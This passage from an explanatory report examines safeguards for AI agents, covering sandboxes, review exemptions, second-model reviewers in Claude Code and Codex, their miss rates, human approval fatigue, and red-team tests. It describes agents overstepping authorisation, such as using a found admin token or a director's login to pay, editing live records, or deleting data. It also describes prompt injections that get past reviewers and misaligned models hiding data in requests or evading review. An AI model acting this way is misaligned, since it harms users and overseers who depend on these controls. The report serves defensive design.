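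Training for success alone made the agent search more, which gave the observer more information. This is worrying because developers usually train agents to succeed at tasks, and such training can make an agent's queries less trustworthy as the agent gets better at its job. Asking the original model to be careful reduced leaks only to 25.5%. Privacy training taught the model to phrase queries differently, and the share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%.

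These rates are probably higher than most firms would see, because the observer had every query from a single task in order and Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agent into leaking. But when they used a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, as the observer and judge on 100 of the tasks, it found more leaks from every version, including 14.3% after the privacy training.

Privacy training still lets the agent choose its own words, so a filter outside the model is a more independent check. When the researchers combined the training with software that removed every named entity, such as a company, from web queries, leaks fell to 1.1% and the agent solved 52.6% of the tasks. For the invoice assistant, such a filter would remove the name "Harlow Print" even when the assistant needed to search for that company.

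### Hijacked and misaligned models

The public-address check does not depend on why the agent chose an address. It stops a hijacked assistant from attaching the bank balance, and it would also stop a misaligned one that chose to do so on its own. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) shows that a model with tampered training can send user data out through an ordinary-looking page request. The check would treat that request like any other unknown address, without needing to recognise the data as private. Checking searches is harder for Safe Url because a model could word a query to hide information in it.

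A choice among permitted addresses can still carry some information. The blog Embrace The Red calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. It also raises the concern that some product teams may not adopt the check, since ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked an earlier version of it.

The warning is another weak point, because the agent that proposed the address writes the conversation around it. A misaligned model could give the manager a plausible reason to click. It could also avoid web addresses and put the balance in an email or a payment reference, if it has those tools.

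OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A match doesn't mean the page is safe. A fraudster's website with false bank details for Harlow Print may have a public address, and the assistant would then load the page automatically, along with any planted instructions.

A match also doesn't mean the user wanted the visit. An assistant could visit hundreds of public pages unrelated to the invoice. Chrome handles this separately, with a second model that judges whether a new site is relevant to the task before the agent goes there. Parker also describes a design that distinguishes sites the agent may only read from those where it may click and type, although the first version tracked only the second group.

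Some evidence suggests that the protections around a model help prevent leaks. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), ChatGPT leaked a secret in none of 48 valid trials, while the model without the surrounding product leaked it in up to 100% of trials. The researchers couldn't tell which part of the product was responsible, so the address check may not have prevented the leaks. By the statistical rule of three, ChatGPT's true leak rate could also be as high as about 6%.

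A firm that finds this too uncertain can stop its agent from contacting live websites. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also searches stored pages by default, according to Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search* (2026). The copies may be out of date, and Lockdown Mode turns off Deep Research. Even then, OpenAI doesn't promise that no data can escape, because it could still leave through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features.

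### Why the proofs leave out searches

A fixed plan doesn't resolve the question for searches either. Dongol's proofs about plan-then-execute agents exclude any tool whose reply depends on the call, and a search engine is the clearest example.

In Dongol's model, a tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it. Outside content arrives through a separate step, and what the attacker supplies there doesn't depend on what the agent sent. A search sends a query and brings back outside content in a single call. An attacker who runs the search engine sees the query, which may contain the user's data, before choosing the reply.

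An attacker who tailors search results to each query undermines relative security, which compares runs in which the attacker sends the same messages. Different secrets can lead the agent to send different queries, and the attacker's messages then differ between runs. The same problem arises when a website builds its pages from values in the address.

The fence is still useful if the plan doesn't need the web after the assistant opens the email, because the monitor can withdraw the search tool at that point. If the firm needs to look up Harlow Print, it can have the assistant search in a fresh session with no access to the mailbox, the accounts or saved memories. The assistant may still find a fraudulent website, but its queries can reveal little more than the supplier's name.

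## Actions that run without review

A firm might reasonably let its assistant run a search in a fresh session without asking anyone. The main review systems for agents make many exceptions like this because checking every file an agent opens would take longer than the work itself. In each of these cases, the operator is trusting the agent's choices.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a feature of Codex that sends requests for extra permission to a second model instead of to the user. They illustrate it with a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI:

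- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so the reviewer never saw them.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

The reviewer therefore looked at 7.2% of the actions. OpenAI reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% for all actions, but this counts the 9,280 unreviewed actions as approved. Those actions ran because whoever set up the sandbox had decided in advance what it would allow. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's guide to the feature, the reviewer sees requests such as edits outside the permitted folders, network connections that the sandbox blocks and visits to new websites.

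Claude Code's auto mode lets two tiers of actions run without review. The first covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any narrow kinds of action the user has chosen always to allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder. Everything else goes to a reviewer, including most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Willison found that the reviewer's default instructions allow some of these actions, such as deleting local files in the agent's working folder.

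### Testing the grounds for an exemption

OpenAI's exemption relies on a sandbox, which limits the damage an agent can do. Anthropic exempts its first tier because reading changes nothing, and its second because people can inspect the edits later through version control, which records each change to a set of files and can restore earlier versions.

Containment is the strongest of these grounds, but it depends on what the sandbox contains and what it connects to. By default, Codex can read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. Anthropic considers limits on both files and the network essential, because an agent with an open network could send out private files, and one with free access to the computer's files could break out of the sandbox and restore its network access. Even with both limits, the assistant can still ruin the supplier list if the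 list is inside the sandbox.

Connections to approved services can also let through more than the operator intended. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, and an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this connection to take a user's files. Anthropic concluded that approving a web domain grants access to every function behind it, and now blocks requests to its servers that don't carry the session's access token. The firm would face the same problem if it approved the bank's website so that the assistant could check a balance, because the site also handles payments. The firm would need to give the assistant a read-only login.

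Exempting reads from review is riskier than it sounds, even leaving aside web requests that disclose information. The overeager assistant that paid Harlow Print with the finance director's login found that login by reading a file in a shared folder. If reads are exempt, review can't catch the problem until the assistant tries to use the password. The exemption is reasonable if something checks that later step, and safer still if nobody leaves passwords where the assistant can read them.

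### Whether people can undo the damage

An operator who wants to exempt reversible actions from review often can't tell from a command whether its effects are reversible. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean`, a standard command for deleting files that a computer can easily rebuild. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. They describe two otherwise similar projects, one where the command deletes only the rebuildable files and another where it also deletes the source code and version history, leaving nothing to restore from.

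Their system, Caper, finds out what a command does before making the result permanent:

1. The software saves a copy of the agent's sandbox and runs the command there with the network off.
2. It records the files that changed, the connections that the command attempted, and any passwords or other protected data that it read.
3. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
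4. If the model approves, the software keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With no checks, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. A rival system, which shows the agent what has changed and leaves it to undo any damage, reduced the rate to 35.3%. Caper reduced it to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it had the full conversation but no report of the effects.

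Agents that could undo their work never did so in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those runs ended in harm. So reversibility protects an operator only if somebody notices the damage and reverses it in time. Some effects can't be reversed, such as sending a password to a stranger. Caper can't help with these unless the sandbox holds the request back, which works for a shell command but not for a bank payment, because nobody can try a real payment and then undo it. Wu and colleagues also didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it.

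### Whether anyone looks in time

Version control has a similar weakness, because an edit may take effect before anyone inspects it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" computing jobs when some of the similarly named jobs belonged to other people. Nobody was attacking the agent. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of these (36.8%) were file edits that auto mode exempts from review. 51 of those edits went beyond what the user had authorised.

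Many of these edits were harmful because the project folder contained live records, such as a list of stored files that the agent was supposed to tidy. When the usual command for the job was missing, the agent edited the list directly. Ji and colleagues stress that their test is not comparable with ordinary traffic because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also used one model in simulated settings. The share of harmful edits would probably be much lower in a normal software project, where most edits change code that nobody has run yet.

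The invoice assistant's folder is closer to the simulated one. Suppose the firm keeps its supplier list there as a file. Changing Harlow Print's account number would then be an ordinary edit, exempt from review. Version control would record the old and new numbers, but if the next payment run is at six that evening and the bookkeeper reads the change log on Fridays, the payment could go out before the bookkeeper sees the change, and the record would mostly help explain what happened.

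Anthropic does exclude a few locations from the exemption. Its documentation lists protected paths, including the folders that hold the version history and Claude Code's own settings, where the agent needs approval to make changes except in a few special modes. A firm could protect its supplier list the same way.

### Reviewing the code an agent writes

Edits to a program are reversible until someone runs the program or ships it to customers. Suppose the assistant writes a short script to read the totals from invoices and saves it in the project folder, where the firm's server runs it every night. If the script reads an overdue balance as the current total, the firm will overpay on many nights when the assistant isn't running. Auto mode's reviewer checks a script's contents when the agent runs it, but here the server runs it, and the agent's dangerous action, choosing what to write in the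 script, was exempt from review.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The model can search the whole project and run the code, whereas earlier reviewers mostly saw only the changed lines. OpenAI found that a model with those abilities caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms.

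They also trained it to prefer precision (being right when it comments) over recall (finding every problem), on the grounds that developers ignore a reviewer that cries wolf. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking the comment) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm),

where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct. Suppose a bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm costs another ten. The reviewer should then comment if it is at least 21% sure. If the bug would cost sixty hours, as a fault in a payment script easily might, it should comment at 0.4%. The right balance therefore depends heavily on the code, and OpenAI lets developers adjust it for each project. A firm whose scripts move money should probably accept many more false alarms than the default produces.

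By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex. Of these comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human work. OpenAI takes the similar figures as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code as on people's.

This is decent evidence that the reviewer finds ordinary bugs in agents' work. It is much weaker evidence about bugs hidden by a model, because the figures count only problems that the reviewer raised. Codex and its reviewer are also the same model trained for different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge having no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. In another test, as the reviewer's thinking time was reduced, it began missing known problems in model-written code sooner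 than in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams against treating a review without comments as a guarantee, which is especially sensible for a reviewer trained to stay silent when unsure.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent chooses

Since nobody can review every action, operators also need limits that don't depend on judging each one, such as the refund cap in OpenAI's customer service comparison. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls that a human in its position would be subject to.

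A spending cap makes the worst case easy to calculate. If the firm's bank account pays out no more than £2,000 a day and the bookkeeper would take 30 days to notice a theft, the firm could lose £60,000. A further cap of £5,000 a month would reduce this to £5,000, or £10,000 if the 30 days fell across two calendar months. The calculation holds whatever caused the loss, as long as the assistant can't raise the cap. But it depends on the bookkeeper noticing within 30 days, so a firm with a cap still needs someone to read the statements.

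Narrow credentials limit the agent in a similar way. In Cowork, the user's passwords stay outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a token with reduced powers that lasts one session and can be revoked separately by an administrator. Administrators can also limit the agent to reading a folder, or let it read and write but not delete. Read-only access to the supplier list would prevent the evening payment to the changed account, but somebody would have to spend a few minutes adding each new supplier.

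Network rules can help even when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious task, and Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks whether the user wanted the action would find nothing wrong, since the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network connections and file access would have protected the credentials.

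Operators can also forbid particular actions. Claude Code first checks rules that deny an action, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow it, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a denial. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, denials apply even when the user has turned off all permission prompts. The program enforces these rules regardless of how the model justifies an action.

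A rule against a shell command matches only the text of the command, and the same program can often run under different wording. Anthropic therefore advises against treating such rules as a security boundary and recommends using a sandbox as well. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the operating system enforces the sandbox, which also covers any script or program that a command starts. Auto mode's "hard denies" are a fixed policy that forbids sending code or secrets outside even at the user's request, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls under it.

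*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with enforced ones for four coding agents. In one run, an agent tried to clear a lock on a calendar system with an administrative function that deletes data. It tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the enforced gate refused it seven times. The gate refused requests in only 5 of 90 steps, and with neither a gate nor a written prohibition, agents did what the rules were meant to prevent in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers are too small to show how much the gate improved on written rules, and the study's preset tests were inconclusive, but the calendar run is a good reason to have a gate.

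### How users widen the exemptions

Developers set the default exemptions, but users often add much larger ones. Anthropic reported in August 2026 on the settings of people who use Claude Code from the command line:

| Setting or habit | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who have made their own rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who allow any shell command | 5% |
| Users with a rule for a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything | another 43% |
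| Users who have turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission prompts off | 25% |

The share of users with their own rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. OpenAI has found that its staff have such rules too, and a sizeable minority let Codex run any command that begins with "python" outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the protections off.

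A rule that allows one program, Python, in effect exempts almost anything the computer can do from review, because an agent can write Python code to do it. Such rules also outlast the task that prompted them. When a user clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves the rule for every future session in that project. A manager who clicked it in March to get an invoice out on time may have forgotten by June that the rule exists.

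Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, though Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. The ignored rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. These figures also don't show that users are careless. Many may run their agents on spare machines where little can go wrong, and Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more.

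### The cost of tighter limits

Tighter limits make agents slower, more expensive and less successful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without the restrictions that a cautious company might impose. The strictest version allowed connections only to a fixed list of 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%.

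Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the remaining 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. More often they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. In two tasks the researchers studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source code because the agent couldn't download it.

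The losses were also concentrated in tasks that an operator could have identified in advance. In the 50 tasks where the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest policy, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. In the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before giving an agent any work, a firm could run its usual procedures under a proposed policy to see which ones fail. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the losses from the restrictions, so their results can't show whether the added security was worth them.

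Isolating an agent may give a company a firmer boundary but make it harder to see what the agent does inside it. The sealed environment that contains Cowork also keeps out the security software that many companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Developers at both companies worry that people will switch off limits they find too restrictive. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users moved to Codex's Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox. Suppose a strict sandbox would prevent 95% of harm, but users turn it off in a quarter of their sessions. If the risk is spread evenly across sessions, the strict sandbox prevents only 71% of harm, less than a looser one that prevents 80% and stays on. The strict sandbox may do even worse in practice, since people are most likely to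 turn it off for complicated jobs that need wide access.

This is a good argument against badly fitted limits, but not for loose ones. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe. OpenAI advises users who face too many reviews to adjust the sandbox to their normal work, for example by adding a folder or by allowing one exact testing command rather than every command that begins with "python". A company can also lock the settings so that employees can't turn off the prompts, though some may then use an agent that the company doesn't know about.

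Limits outside the agent's software are less disruptive. The firm's daily payment cap at the bank never interrupts the assistant while it reads invoices or writes scripts, and most weeks nobody would notice it. But when the firm has to pay £9,000 for a new printer, someone will raise the cap, and unless the increase expires automatically, it may still be in place when the next doctored invoice arrives.

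## Review of proposed actions by people and by a second model

A payment cap blocks a genuine £9,000 printer purchase as well as a £9,000 fraud, so someone has to judge each payment above the cap. The firm could ask the manager every time, or use a second model to compare the proposed payment with the manager's request. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer review by a second model in their coding agents, and many users now get it by default. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current guide for Claude Code, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode, which uses this kind of review.

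### How auto mode's reviewer decides

Actions that aren't exempt go to the reviewer, which works in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to the question of whether to block the action, without any written reasoning. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs.
2. If the answer is yes, the same model gets the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully this time. The software blocks the action only if the second answer is also yes.

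Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic pays for reasoning only when something looks suspicious.

Under its instructions, the reviewer must judge what the agent may do from the user's messages, and treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches (separate lines of work on a project), and "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix, because it is a question.

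Taken literally, this rule would stop an agent from doing anything useful, since people use agents so that they don't have to choose every step. In practice, the reviewer first checks whether the action matches one of more than twenty default descriptions of danger, such as destroying data, switching off logging or changing things that belong to other people. Anthropic now sorts the rules into four tiers:

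- A hard denial blocks the action whatever the user has said.
- A soft denial blocks it unless one of the next two tiers applies.
- An exception lifts a soft denial for routine actions, such as installing software that the project already lists.
- Explicit intent lifts a soft denial if the user's message directly and specifically describes the exact action.

"Clean up the repo" therefore doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

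If the firm put a similar reviewer in front of its payment tool, with a soft denial for payments to anyone the manager hasn't named, the reviewer should block "pay the invoice in this email", as the strict version of IntentFlow does. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so a firm using it would depend more on the reviewer to detect when a question was necessary.

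### What the reviewer can see

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose, because the agent might persuade the reviewer to allow an action by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved" it. It also removes tool results, where a stranger's instructions would appear. Anthropic argues that the reviewer rarely needs tool results. If an agent reads a file that tells it to send passwords to a website, and then tries to do so, the reviewer can see from the user's messages that the user never asked for this.

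Anthropic tested other arrangements on 52 real overeager actions. The reviewer did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had clearly requested. The test set was small, so the ranking is less certain than the reasoning behind it.

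Without tool results, the reviewer can't distinguish Harlow Print's account number from a thief's, so it will either interrupt the genuine payment or allow the theft. A more capable reviewer with the same material would have the same problem.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context, such as whether code is being sent to a public or private destination. The reviewer also gets the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. A firm could similarly have ordinary software look up Harlow Print's stored account number and pass it to the reviewer, which could then check the proposed action against it without reading the PDF.

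The reviewer's rules also have to be stored where the agent and outsiders can't easily change them. Auto mode ignores reviewer settings stored in the project folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions. But the reviewer and the agent both read the project's file of standing instructions, so anyone who can edit that file can influence both.

### Codex's reviewer

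OpenAI chose to show its reviewer different information. Codex's Auto-review handles only requests that need approval, mostly to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI typically gives the reviewer a compact record of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. The reviewer does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does.

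A reviewer of this kind could read Harlow Print's invoice and notice that the account number differs from the one in the supplier list, but it could also be misled by the white text.

Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer makes only one decision, which is easier to test and improve when a separate model makes it.

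After a denial, Codex gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. In more than half of the cases inside OpenAI, it then found an acceptable way to continue. The software interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer examines the retry too. This is close to Dongol's Call Approval, except that the reviewer can still refuse.

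### How often the reviewers are wrong

Both companies published error rates when they introduced their reviewers. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode independently on the ambiguous tasks that exposed the problem with exempt file edits.

| Reviewer | Actions tested | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | | 0.4% |
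| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | |
| Auto mode, tested by Ji and colleagues | 160 actions on ambiguous tasks that reached the reviewer | 70.3% | 31.9% |

OpenAI reports its results the other way round, as 90.3% of overeager cases and 99.3% of injection cases denied.

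The 17% is the most realistic of the miss rates, because real agents attempted those actions in real sessions. But it represents only about nine misses. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with such a result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's miss rate on overeager actions is about 9% to 30%. For the synthetic leaks, the same formula gives a narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, because that test was much larger.

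The formula also accounts only for chance, not for how the actions were selected. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. A reviewer may also find those harder to notice.

OpenAI's miss rate for overeager actions in the table is about half of Anthropic's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, and invented cases may be easier to recognise. The injection figure covers only attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added attacks that delete or tamper with data, the share denied fell to 90.2%, although they considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

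The first stage of auto mode's review, a fast filter, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones when used alone. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This trade-off is sensible for someone writing software all day, but a firm reviewing a few dozen payments a week might prefer the filter alone, with a person checking whatever it flags.

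Even a low false alarm rate can mean that most refusals are wrong. Suppose one reviewed action in a thousand is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so five refusals in six would be mistakes. Users who learn this from experience may start overruling refusals without reading them.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push. In others, it relied on the user having approved something similar once before. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm. The same error could let the invoice assistant add a late fee in April because the manager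 had approved one in March.

This weakness helps explain the results of Ji and colleagues, whose tasks left unclear how much the user had authorised. When they also counted the file edits that skip review, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a very different workload, which is fair, but people do give agents ambiguous instructions, such as "Pay the invoice in this email".

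### How well people review

A reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six may still catch more than the people it replaces. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because attentive users would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless. Testing whether they are careless requires showing them prompts they ought to refuse.

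In a study it reported in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

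The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and refused only six that it allowed. Adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth.

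The study probably underestimates what a careful person can do. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a bookkeeper checking an unfamiliar account number has the firm's money to protect. The 89% is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4% comes from an earlier version of the reviewer and a different set of actions. Still, even if the testers had tripled their score of 13.6%, they would have been far below 89%.

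People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, such as how to organise the code, so the figure is better evidence that people read plans than that they would spot a danger in one. Still, it suggests that the manager would do better with one list of the week's payments, with any new account highlighted, than with forty separate pop-ups.

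Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

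### Outside tests of the reviewers

In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic improved the reviewer, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are better evidence of improvement, because Anthropic could adjust the reviewer to the attacks it had been shown.

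Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also raises the question of whether a reviewer should step in when the agent introduces a risky change or when the change takes effect. For example, a reviewer that blocks every new bank account in a supplier list will interrupt many honest updates, but one that waits until the payment has only one chance to stop a theft, and by then the fraudulent account is on the approved list.

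Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks optimised against an older Claude model. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with three recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
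| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These figures are stronger evidence about OpenAI's reviewer than about Anthropic's. Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Zero successes in 720 attempts would normally suggest a true rate below about 0.4%, but the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent. Counting each scenario once puts the limit closer to 4%. The test also used a browser connection without either company's own browser protections, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The test can't settle whether a reviewer should read tool results, because the two products also differ in their models and in many other ways.

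Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, explain the general problem. If an agent ignores an injection, it never proposes the attacker's call, and nobody learns whether the defence would have allowed it. They therefore put calls directly to the defence, whether or not an agent would have made them. Starting from the 97 AgentDojo tasks, they generate calls that each task doesn't need and calculate

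leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls tested).

The weight reflects the harm a call could do. An unnecessary look at a bank balance counts as 1, while an irreversible payment to a stranger counts as 27. A separate score measures how many of the necessary calls the defence allows, because a defence that refused every call would have no leakage.

Of five defences tested, including auto mode, two had almost identical leakage, yet agents using one completed 37 percentage points more tasks than agents using the other. Neither a low rate of successful attacks nor a high rate of completed tasks is therefore a reliable sign that a defence would refuse an unnecessary payment.

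Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a prompt injection that, by Rehberger's account, gets past auto mode 80% of the time.

### Can a check that sometimes changes its mind provide security?

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had objected to the whole approach when Anthropic launched it in March. Willison called AI-based protections against prompt injection "non-deterministic by nature" and would rather run agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Such rules always give the same answer to the same request, whereas Sharma and colleagues' leakage scores changed when they asked the same questions twice.

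The reviewing model's randomness is probably a smaller problem than the fact that nobody can work out in advance which actions it will allow. A developer could make the model give the same answer every time, but it would then repeat the same mistakes. An average miss rate is still a fair guide for accidents, because an overeager agent isn't looking for dangerous actions that the reviewer allows. But an attacker looks for them and can use any they find repeatedly. A reviewer that misses 11% of a fixed set of dangerous commands might miss most of the attacks from someone who has studied it.

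The developers reply that auto mode should be compared with human reviewers. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that auto mode's risks of prompt injection and data theft are "far lower than the average human reviewer", and that almost everyone at Anthropic uses it. After seeing the August results, Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed to the 11% of commands that it missed, asked for more independent evidence, and gave the example of a malicious software package with ordinary-looking setup instructions.

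The reply is a good defence of replacing permission prompts, but it doesn't answer the argument for a sandbox. People stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, so doing better than them is a low standard for a security control. Both companies accept part of this criticism. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Trębacz and colleagues found in their own tests that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

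In exchange, they get judgement about cases that fixed rules can't describe. A reviewer told that the manager asked for Harlow Print, for example, could object to a payment to the other Harlow. So a firm has good reason to use a reviewer within fixed limits that rule out any action whose worst outcome the firm couldn't survive.

A misaligned model is harder for these reviewers to handle than an overeager one. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection against scheming. A model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. They recommend other monitoring for this, including reading the model's reasoning. Auto mode's reviewer doesn't read the agent's prose, which removes one way to deceive it, but a misaligned assistant could still do harm without deceptive prose, for example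 by paying a real supplier at a harmful moment.

After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards. Some of them now monitor the full sequence of actions instead of single actions.

### Handing work to another agent

A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request also has to know which messages came from the user. Suppose the invoice assistant asks a payments agent to "settle the Harlow account", and this message appears where a user's request normally would. A reviewer that sees only the payments agent's conversation would conclude that the user wants the account settled. Paying Harlow Print's overdue balance as well as the new invoice would then look authorised, though the manager didn't ask anyone to pay the balance or involve a second agent.

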